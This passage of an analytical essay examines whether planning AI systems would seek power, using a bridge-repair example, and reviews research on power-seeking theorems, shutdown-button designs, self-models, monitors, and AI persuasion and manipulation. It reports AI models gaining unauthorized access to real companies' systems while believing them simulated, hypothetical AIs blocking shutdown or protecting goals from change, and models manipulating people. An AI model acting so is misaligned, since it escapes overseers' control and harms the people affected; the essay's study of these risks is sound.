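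The general theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one with the states relabelled, and neither set shares states with the agent's other options. Then, for any initial assignment of rewards to states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one.

The conditions are strict: the world has a finite number of states, the agent sees them all, rewards depend only on the state, and the agent's policy is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, and that designers try to specify good rewards instead of shuffling them. They also say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. The paper's most alarming claim, that optimal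 agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture.

### Replies to the counting argument

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires, but lets it care about its own choices as well as their results. In a single decision between two options, such as seizing the county's budget or leaving it alone, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

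Gallow finds some biases when a decision has more options or several stages. The agent tends to keep its desires and to prefer acts with predictable results. The second bias can be mild, as in one example with three options, where the agent picks the most predictable 38% of the time and the least predictable 29%.

It also favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose somebody offers it a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when it takes one. The first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it will probably wait. But favouring more choices is different from wanting to survive. Gallow describes a game in which the agent can take a safe option and stop, or play Russian roulette and, if it lives, choose again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it will probably play, other things being equal.

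Gallow concludes that the convergence thesis is "mostly false". The disagreement with Turner and colleagues depends largely on what the agent can have preferences about. Their robot is rewarded only for the states it reaches, so it can't have a preference against the act of resisting shutdown. Gallow's agent can have that preference, and so can an AI that ranks whole trajectories.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that writers often confuse: that power would help agents reach many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. An argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, but the usual evidence supports only the first. For example, money would help Thorstad reach many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about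 other people and the law.

Thorstad's best objection to the theorem replaces the robot's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can never leave. By the same counting argument, most goals now favour Dreamland. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make a dangerous robot harmless by adding enough harmless states to Dreamland. But if a clever robot would see that Dreamland is equivalent to shutdown, the number of states was not a good guide to behaviour in the original case either.

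He also doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by shuffling rewards. Someone who values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 could in theory have had the numbers the other way round, but their upbringing made that very unlikely. An AI's training could make such a swap unlikely too.

These objections show that the count can't be used as a forecast, but they don't show that training will produce good values. Thorstad's evidence for that is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cancer cure sooner, and it refused for sensible reasons. An answer in a conversation is little guide to what a system would do over months of work, and Zhou and Ackerman found that the preferences models state don't reliably change how well they write. Judging a particular AI requires estimating how much its best plan would improve with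 more power, how much it would lose, by its own ranking, in getting that power, and how likely the attempt is to fail.

### Planning in an altered model

Holtman proposes removing one of these incentives by changing the model the AI uses to plan. The AI first learns a model of the world. Engineers then alter a copy of that model so that pressing the stop button has no effect on the AI. The AI uses the altered copy to search for the best action, then carries out that action in the real world, where the button works.

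Suppose the bridge AI's plan has a 70% chance of success if nobody interferes, and there is a 10% chance that officials press the button. Blocking the button would take effort that lowers the chance of success by 2 percentage points.

| | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 0.9 × 70% = 63% | 68% |
| Altered model | 70% | 68% |

The altered model keeps the AI from blocking the button, as it would with an accurate model. Holtman's design also stops the AI after a fixed time, or if its expected score rises above a limit, because a sudden jump may mean the AI has become too powerful to oversee.

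Holtman argues that only the agent in the altered model has the goal, while the real agent just carries out the chosen action. On this view, the objection that a clever AI would realize the real button threatens its goal confuses the two agents. This reply works if engineers can keep the model, the goal and the search separate. In an agent built on a language model, one network may do all three jobs, leaving no separate model to alter.

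Even when the parts are separate, the AI may have indirect reasons to block the button. If the people in its model would give in to its demands more readily once they couldn't reach the button, blocking it could help the AI reach its goal, even though the button does nothing in that model. The AI could also damage the button by accident, through an error in its model or a random action it takes to learn. Holtman says that no technique can reduce these risks to zero, and recommends using several independent safety mechanisms.

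A simpler change is to shorten the planning horizon. An AI that plans only a week ahead will never spend a year building up money or influence. Holtman sees this as useful because overseers then have fewer long schemes to look for. But the AI would also see no benefit in a two-week survey, so it would lose the 15 points the survey was worth.

### The optimizer's curse

Searching more plans also makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the bridge AI compares 100 plans that each have a 55% chance of success. Its estimates are right on average, but the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The AI will pick the plan it overestimates most. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the AI will estimate that plan's chance of success at about 80%, which is about 25 points too high.

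*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the problem. In its example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum, three options are equally good, and the estimate for the one that looks best is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations, or 8.5 points on the bridge scale. With 10,000 plans, the estimate would be about 38.5 points too high. The AI would then be almost certain that its chosen plan would succeed, when the real chance was still 55%.

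The overstatement shrinks if some plans really are much better than others, a pattern that survived Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the paper's figures. Their remedy is to pull every estimate towards the average, and to pull harder when the estimates are less reliable. Suppose the true chances of success vary around 55% with a standard deviation of 5 points. Bayes' rule then keeps only a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average:

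5² / (5² + 10²) = 0.2

The best-looking of 100 plans would appear to have an 83% chance, but its corrected chance is about 61%. The search still gains about 6 points, though without the correction the gain would appear to be 28. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a second paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis.

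In a real planner, the curse would make the chosen plans succeed less often than the planner forecast. The AI's estimates could be right on average across all 100 plans and still be about 25 points too high for the plan it picked. A judge can test for this in a simulation by having the AI choose from 3, 100 and 10,000 candidates, then carrying out its choices and some plans picked at random. The planner isn't correcting for the curse if its choices fall short of their forecasts, the random plans don't, and the gap grows with the number of candidates.

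The curse also makes the AI more likely to choose plans that it understands badly. If ten familiar plans have errors of 2 points and ten unfamiliar ones have errors of 20, and all are equally good, the best-looking familiar plan will appear about 3 points better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 31. An AI that searches widely for unprecedented ways to get what it wants is therefore likely to fail more often than it predicts. If it doesn't know this, the curse makes a takeover attempt less likely to succeed without making the AI less likely to try.

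### Planning in current systems

Some neural networks look ahead without anyone programming them to search. The clearest evidence comes from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, whose policy network suggests moves without a search tree. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, tested it on difficult puzzles with one best line of play each. Altering the network's internal activity at the squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of the next move. The network was therefore using information about moves it hadn't yet played.

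Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines, which a search requires. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), habits from training can also override the look-ahead, so a network may contain the beginnings of a good plan but play a different move. These results show that networks can learn to plan, but not how well language models plan, because chess has fixed rules and may reward look-ahead unusually well.

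In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, totaling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to forecast the other's move before choosing its own. Moves were placed on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but a fair test would compare their forecasts with those of a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move.

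The forecasts failed badly when a deadline approached. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline but won six of its eight games with a deadline, often after rivals had come to predict restraint from it. In one game, Gemini wrote that its rival's repeated bluffs might hide a real attack but still forecast restraint.

In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then escalated sharply. Payne interprets this as the model exploiting a reputation it had built, which would mean it planned many turns ahead. But GPT-5.2 was just as restrained in the games without a deadline, where it made no such final move. A model that is cautious until it is about to lose would behave the same way without planning 18 turns ahead.

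The models also seem not to have searched part of the tree. The scale included eight kinds of concession, and no model chose one in any game, even when losing. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard to choose, or that the models judged any concession too damaging to their reputation. If the first explanation is right, the models dropped options before comparing them.

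## The AI's model of itself

A planner that searches backwards from the end of a plan keeps the highest score at each of its own future choices, which assumes that it will still be there to make those choices and will make them well. The bridge AI can't be sure of either. It may be unable to check a contractor's calculations, or it may forget a rule it set itself in March, as one AI store manager forgot its own policy. The county may give it new instructions in May or switch it off. All of these affect how a plan ends, so the AI has to predict them like any other event.

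The AI also has to predict how people will respond to it. If contractors learn that the AI accepts any bid within its budget, they will all bid the whole budget. To foresee this, the AI needs a model of how it looks to other people. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), one problem with building an AI that is part of the real world is that other agents may predict it. Hibbard proposes a design in which the AI models itself, partly to avoid this problem.

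### Following through

Suppose the AI can arrange a full repair in two stages, with preparatory work in spring and new bearings in summer. The finished repair is worth 10 and an abandoned one is worth 0. A simple patch is certain to work and is worth 7. A planner that takes its own follow-through for granted compares 10 with 7 and starts the repair. But if the AI gives itself only a 60% chance of carrying out the second stage, starting is worth

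0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

and it should choose the patch.

Philosophers have argued about this kind of choice since the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces their standard case, Professor Procrastinate, to Holly Smith. A student wants comments on a paper before a job talk. The best outcome is that the professor agrees to review it and does so. The worst is that she agrees but never reviews it, and this is what would happen if she agreed. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions open to her. Actualists say she should decline, because she would not do the review if she agreed. A planner that keeps the highest score at every future choice reasons like a possibilist.

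Each view has an awkward result. Possibilism recommends a step that leads to the worst outcome, and actualism lets the professor off because of her own bad habits. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, propose weighing the options by the chance that the person will follow through. In expected-value terms, starting is the better choice if that chance is greater than

(value of the safe option − value of abandoning) / (value of finishing − value of abandoning)

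For the bridge, this is 7/10, or 70%. If abandoning the repair would leave the bridge dangerous, with a value of −20, the AI would need to be more than 90% sure of finishing. If the patch were worth only 1 and abandoning the repair still 0, 10% would be enough. Cohen and Timmerman's medical cases follow the same pattern. Suppose a treatment takes two injections and the doctor might not give the second. If the first alone would kill a patient who would otherwise stay ill, the doctor shouldn't start. If the patient will die tomorrow without treatment, the doctor should.

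The AI can also try to raise the 60% chance of finishing. If signing a contractor in advance for the summer work costs 0.5 and raises the chance to 85%, the repair is worth 8, more than the patch.

### AIXI, an agent outside its universe

The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent leaves all this out. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, chooses its action aₖ at step k by the rule

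aₖ = argmax Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The alternating sums and maxima are a backward search over everything that could happen up to the last step, m, and the r's are the rewards along the way. The final sum supplies the probabilities. It covers every program q that would output the observations and rewards if given the agent's actions as input. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so each extra bit halves the weight. If only two programs fit what the agent has seen so far, one of 10 bits and one of 13, the shorter has 8 times the weight of the longer and a probability of 8/9.

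No computer, however fast, can carry out this rule. It would need the output of every program, and no general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing so far will ever print something. A computer can raise its estimates of the weights towards the true values by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close they are.

All of AIXI's hypotheses are computable programs and AIXI is not computable, so none of them can contain AIXI. Its actions enter each program from outside, like button presses in a video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same comparison. AIXI could learn that its rewards stop after somebody presses a certain button, but it has no hypothesis in which the button changes how it chooses actions.

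### Agents inside their world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a full model of it. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, so events can damage or alter her, and she can alter herself. The idea of choosing also becomes unclear, because her choice is a fact about the world that she might predict.

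Their main example is an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns probability zero to taking the $10, and the usual formula for predicting what would happen if it took the $10 gives 0/0.

An agent that reasons by logical proof does even worse. Suppose it looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement that if it takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. P would then be true, because the agent would never take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove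 that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, any statement with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

Practical AI systems don't choose this way, but the example illustrates a general problem. An agent that wrongly expects an action to go badly won't take it, so it never finds out that it was wrong. *Embedded Agency* surveys such problems but doesn't solve them. It also covers how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself, and how it can keep its own parts from working against it.

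### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, give the agent beliefs about its own behaviour. Their Self-AIXI has a probability ω for each policy π that it might be following, as well as a probability w for each environment ν that it might be in. After a history h, it values an action a at

Q(h, a) = Σ ω(π | h) Σ w(ν | h) Q(h, a; π, ν)

where the last term is the reward it would expect from taking a now and then following π in ν. It takes the action with the highest value and searches no further ahead. The 60% calculation is a small case of this formula, with one policy that finishes the repair and one that gives up.

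Self-AIXI can improve without a long search because it always picks an action that it estimates to be at least as good as the behavior it predicted for itself. That action goes into its record, so it predicts better behavior for itself next time. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning is similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will follow. In Catt and colleagues' experiments, a practical approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

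Catt and colleagues also offered a proof that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's, under an extra condition that they expected to hold except in exotic cases. The bridge example shows how convergence can fail. Suppose the county has to make the same choice every year. If Self-AIXI started the full repair, it would finish it, because at the second stage finishing is worth 10 and giving up is worth 0. But it gives itself only a 60% chance of finishing, so it patches the bridge every year, gets 7 instead of 10, and never learns that its estimate was wrong.

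Looking two steps ahead would solve this example, but Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, prove that no fixed number of steps is always enough. For any number, there is an environment and a way of measuring program length for which the agent never settles on the best response. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, which allows a proof that its performance is near-optimal in the long run. An AI that once started the full repair at random would discover that it finishes what it starts. However, random actions can do lasting damage to the agent or the bridge.

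### Predicting the agent and the world together

Self-AIXI's starting beliefs about itself are independent of its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct way to join them, which is to predict actions and observations as one long sequence. They proved that this method can fail even in a world that repeats each action back to the agent. It fails only on an unusually awkward sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would produce one.

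Meulemans and colleagues' hypotheses are whole universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent's choices then become evidence about anything that resembles it. Suppose two counties use copies of the same AI and share a crane. Each AI can book only the days it needs or try to book the whole week. If both book only what they need, each county gains 3. If both try for the week, each gains 1. If only one does, it gains 4 and the other gains 0. Whatever the other AI does, booking the week gains 1 more, so standard game theory recommends it. But an AI that is 90% sure its copy will do the same as it does calculates

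booking only what it needs: 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7

booking the week: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3

and leaves the other county its share.

Treating a choice as evidence looks like the mistake of the county that turned down a helpful consultant because repairs with consultants usually ran late. Meulemans and colleagues answer that an agent inside the universe doesn't intervene from outside, so it has to predict its own deliberation along with other events. This answer works if the agent knows what led to its choice. An AI that knows a repair is hard will compare 40% with 30% and hire the consultant, but one that doesn't know why it hired consultants in the past could still wrongly turn the consultant down.

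Their framework also deals with an apparent regress, in which the AI predicts a contractor who is predicting the AI, and so on. It uses an imaginary oracle that answers questions about what machines that consult it will do. The answers form a fixed point, like a forecast about a bank that remains accurate after customers read it. With the oracle, the AI's hypotheses include the universe it is in, and its predictions converge to the truth.

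The theory is still far from an engineering method. Its agents are uncomputable and must all share one oracle. Nobody knows how much of the benefit a neural network would keep if it only approximated them. Joining beliefs about self and world can also make the $5 problem worse, because the agent may take any departure from its habits as evidence that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or way of deciding.

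### What current models know about themselves

Existing language models face a simpler version of the problem, and researchers can measure how well they predict their own behaviour. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports Ackerman's finding that models can sometimes anticipate what answers they will give and use that information.

There is much more evidence on whether models know what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline nine contracts in a row, gaining $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. Barkan and colleagues chose the contracts so that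 a model could do about half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but because the estimates were too high, the models accepted too many contracts. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, earned much more as they gained experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling which ones they could do.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder programming tasks and had copies of the model doing the work estimate its chance of success at several stages.

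| Model | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three-quarters through | Estimate after reviewing the result | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so the drop doesn't show growing realism. Reviewing the finished work then restored the confidence. Errors of this size would reverse the bridge AI's decision. If it estimates a 73% chance of success, the two-stage repair seems to be worth 7.3 and beats the patch, but if the true chance is 35%, the repair is worth only 3.5 and the patch is better.

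When reviewers were told to look for bugs, the share of failed tasks to which they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45% across the three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, correcting the estimates against its past results would have worked even better. An employer can do this with any AI that has a track record. The correction fixes the average but doesn't show which jobs will fail, which a planner needs to know. These models are about a year old, and Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve rapidly. They also point out that overconfidence currently limits some risks, since an AI that misjudges its abilities is more likely to try something harmful, fail and get caught.

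Other experiments test whether models can detect their own internal states. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic researchers added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as "all caps", to a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed and named the concept before its own text could have revealed it, so the detection must have been internal. The model may have invented the rest of what it said about the experience. The test in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injects nothing in half of the trials, so a model that always reports a thought would do no better than chance at detecting injections.

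*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found that the wording of the question can hide this ability. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reported only 0.3% of injections. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it reported 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. There were signs of detection inside the model even when it denied noticing anything, so a model's denial is poor evidence about what it can detect. But these experiments test whether a model can detect its current state, and the bridge AI needs to predict what it will do next summer.

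### Simulation or reality

An AI can also be wrong about its own situation. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated.

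Anthropic revised this view in September after finding a fourth incident. The models had seen plenty of evidence that the systems were real but tended to explain it away. One decided that it was working on a replica of the entire internet. Another, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to take it as a sign that the system was real. Making the evidence clearer had little effect on the model's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

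A sincere belief in the simulation wouldn't have justified these actions either. If success in a simulation is worth 1 and an attack on a real company costs 100, an agent that is 90% sure of the simulation should expect

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1

In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time. Anthropic also regrets that in July it inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. One of its automatic monitors would have made the same mistake, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

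### Does a self-model lead to self-preservation?

An AI that can predict changes to itself can also try to prevent them. Suppose the bridge AI has a 40% chance of not finishing only because the county might give it a new goal in May. If the AI cares only about the repair, blocking the new goal raises the value of starting work from 6 to 10. It needs a model of itself to make this calculation. Omohundro uses this reasoning to argue that an AI has a reason to protect its goal. Demski and Garrabrant also assume that an AI has an incentive to resist modification, and one of their open problems is how to get it to allow changes or even help with them.

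But the self-model supplies only the forecast, and the AI's choice also depends on its values. If the AI also values the county's ability to change its mind, and counts overriding the county as a loss of 5, blocking the new goal leaves it with 5 and the patch is still better. Hibbard calls such behaviour unintended actions, not drives or goals, and thinks designers can avoid it by having an AI learn human values accurately.

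An agent can also resist being switched off without a model of itself. AIXI could learn that a button ends its rewards and keep people away from the button, just as it would avoid anything else that reduces its rewards. But to protect its goal, an agent has to represent that it has one and that somebody might change it.

The incidents are some evidence against a general tendency toward self-preservation. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide what had happened, and in some cases the models tried to stop the task. But nobody had threatened to change these models or switch them off, so they had little reason to protect themselves. A more direct test would be to tell the bridge AI in March that it will get a different goal in May. An AI that accepts the change should leave clear notes and contracts that are easy to cancel, while one that is protecting its goal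 might hurry to sign contracts that the county can't get out of.

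## Changing what people believe and do

The bridge AI can use an accurate self-model to predict what it will do next summer, but its plan also depends on people. The inspector has to accept the calculations, a contractor has to turn up and the county treasurer has to release the money. An AI that could shift a crowd's average opinion by a few points might affect an election, but that ability would be little help when a plan needs a particular person's signature. The account of a steering AI therefore depends on the AI being able to reliably get particular people to take particular actions.

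Experiments on persuasion usually measure an average effect. Researchers assign people at random to a persuasive conversation or a neutral one, then compare the groups:

average effect = P(acts | do(persuasive conversation)) − P(acts | do(neutral conversation))

Random assignment makes this the kind of number a planner needs, unlike the county's records of past repairs. But the number describes a whole group and doesn't show which people the conversation changed.

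### Changing opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, they moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group that had none. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, training and prompt would raise this to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

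A planner would need to know whether an average shift of 9.4 points means that everyone moved by 9.4 points, or that one person in ten moved by 94 and the rest didn't move.

There is now little doubt that AI can persuade people well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The groups included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. On political issues, the AI moved opinions by about 14 points relative to a neutral chat, and the debaters moved them by 8.3. About eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, raised the debaters' effect to 9.7 points.

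Among people who initially opposed the AI's position, 48% ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. Some of the 48% might have changed their minds anyway. The other 52% did not end up supporting the position, even though the AI was more persuasive than a champion debater.

### Getting people to act

Two experiments on real petitions come closer to what the bridge AI needs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, recruited 14,779 UK adults. Each person talked for about seven minutes with a model that either tried to persuade them to sign a petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare, or discussed a neutral topic. The researchers counted a signature only if the person submitted the form with their name and email address. The persuasive conversation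 raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

In both experiments, success at changing people's opinions did not reliably predict success at getting them to sign a petition. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between increased support for a petition and signatures was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which was also indistinguishable from zero. Both experiments had few conditions, and the eight strategies produced similar numbers of signatures, so a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. Still, the results don't support assuming that an AI that is better at changing minds is also better at getting people to act.

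The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it. An inspector who thinks the patch is sound but hasn't got round to the paperwork is therefore a much easier case than one who thinks it is dangerous.

### From a thousand people to one

An effect of 19.7 percentage points means 197 extra signatures for every thousand people. If the conversation put nobody off signing, it made no difference to whether the other 803 signed. They either would have signed anyway or still didn't sign.

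Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of winning over each person who would otherwise refuse, and that people decide independently. If it approaches a thousand of them, about 200 should agree, and the number will fall between 175 and 225 about 95% of the time. The AI can predict this total quite accurately without knowing what any one person will do. Simulations of particular people, which predict individual differences poorly, wouldn't help it much.

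How much this matters depends on the plan. If the bridge AI needs any one of twenty contractors to agree, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

If it needs five named officials to agree, the probability is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about one in 3,000. To have an even chance with all five, it would need to win over each of them 87% of the time. No experiment described here comes close to that rate with people who start out unwilling.

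More computing power alone seems unlikely to close the gap. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their 2025 results that training a model with ten times as much computation would add about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. Later training can matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had effects 3.5 points apart.

### Information, tailoring and deception

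The amount of information an AI provides seems to explain much of its effect on opinions. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the contest with debaters, the AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation, although slower and shorter messages may have changed more than the number of claims.

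Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting people to sign the petition, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. How much people felt they had learned correlated with how much their opinions changed, but not with whether they signed.

A test with real money complicates this again. Claude Opus 4.6 and professional canvassers each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%. Facts about what an action achieves may motivate people more than facts about an issue, but the experiment didn't test Claude with other instructions, so it can't show that the facts explain Claude's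 larger effect.

Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average in the 2025 experiments. Other researchers have found larger benefits from matching messages to people's psychological profiles, perhaps because they defined tailoring differently. The models in the 2025 experiments knew a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and sometimes nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had exchanged emails with an inspector for a year would know far more, so the small effect is weak evidence about how much tailoring would help it.

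There is also little evidence that lying makes an AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. The most persuasive models and prompts did tend to be less accurate, though. In the contest with debaters, true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and people's suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false (r = 0.05). An inspector may therefore fail to notice when an AI lies, even though the AI may have little to gain from lying.

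### Does manipulation work?

Manipulation influences people by bypassing their reasoning, for example by exaggerating a danger, whereas rational persuasion gives them reasons they can examine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured separately how often a model tries to manipulate people and whether it succeeds. They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in conversations about public policy, investments and health supplements.

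Two versions of the model had a hidden goal. One was instructed not to deceive, and the other was instructed to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. A control group read information cards that also argued for one side. The table shows the share of people who did what the model or the cards favoured. The rows about switching include only people who initially leaned the other way.

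| Outcome | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: gave up some of a bonus as a donation | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: put a bonus into the chosen strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
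| Health: gave up some of a bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model not told to. These rates are approximate because another language model counted the cues, and it agreed with human judges on only 57% of difficult cases. The higher rate of cues made no significant difference to any of the policy outcomes.

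Instructing the AI to manipulate people made them more likely to switch supplements, but hardly more likely to pay for one. In all three subjects, the AI's advantage over the cards was smaller for spending than for the beliefs it affected most. For donations and supplements, the difference in spending wasn't statistically significant. The cards were persuasive too, so the table shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading, which is less than the full effect of persuasion.

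Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, and some other cues with more. The model may have used fear and guilt more on people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that these appeals backfire. Indian participants' results differed from those of UK or US participants in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a planner couldn't safely apply one country's success rate to another.

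### Outside the experiment

These experiments made persuasion easier than it would usually be. Researchers paid people to take part, and nobody argued the other side. The actions were minor, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus. By contrast, an inspector who approves an unsafe patch could lose their job, and they can ask a colleague before deciding.

The effects also fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the contest with debaters, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation test, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to donate. Fading would hurt a plan that needs lasting loyalty much more than one that needs a single action, such as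 an inspector's approval of a bridge, which may already be open by the time the inspector has doubts.

### Long relationships and many tries

One reply is that an AI could keep talking to the same person for months instead of stopping after nine minutes, and could try again after every refusal. If each request had an independent 20% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 89% of the time.

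But requests to the same person aren't independent. Suppose half of all inspectors would agree to any given request with a 40% chance and the other half would never agree. The first request still succeeds 20% of the time on average, but ten requests succeed only about half the time:

0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 50%

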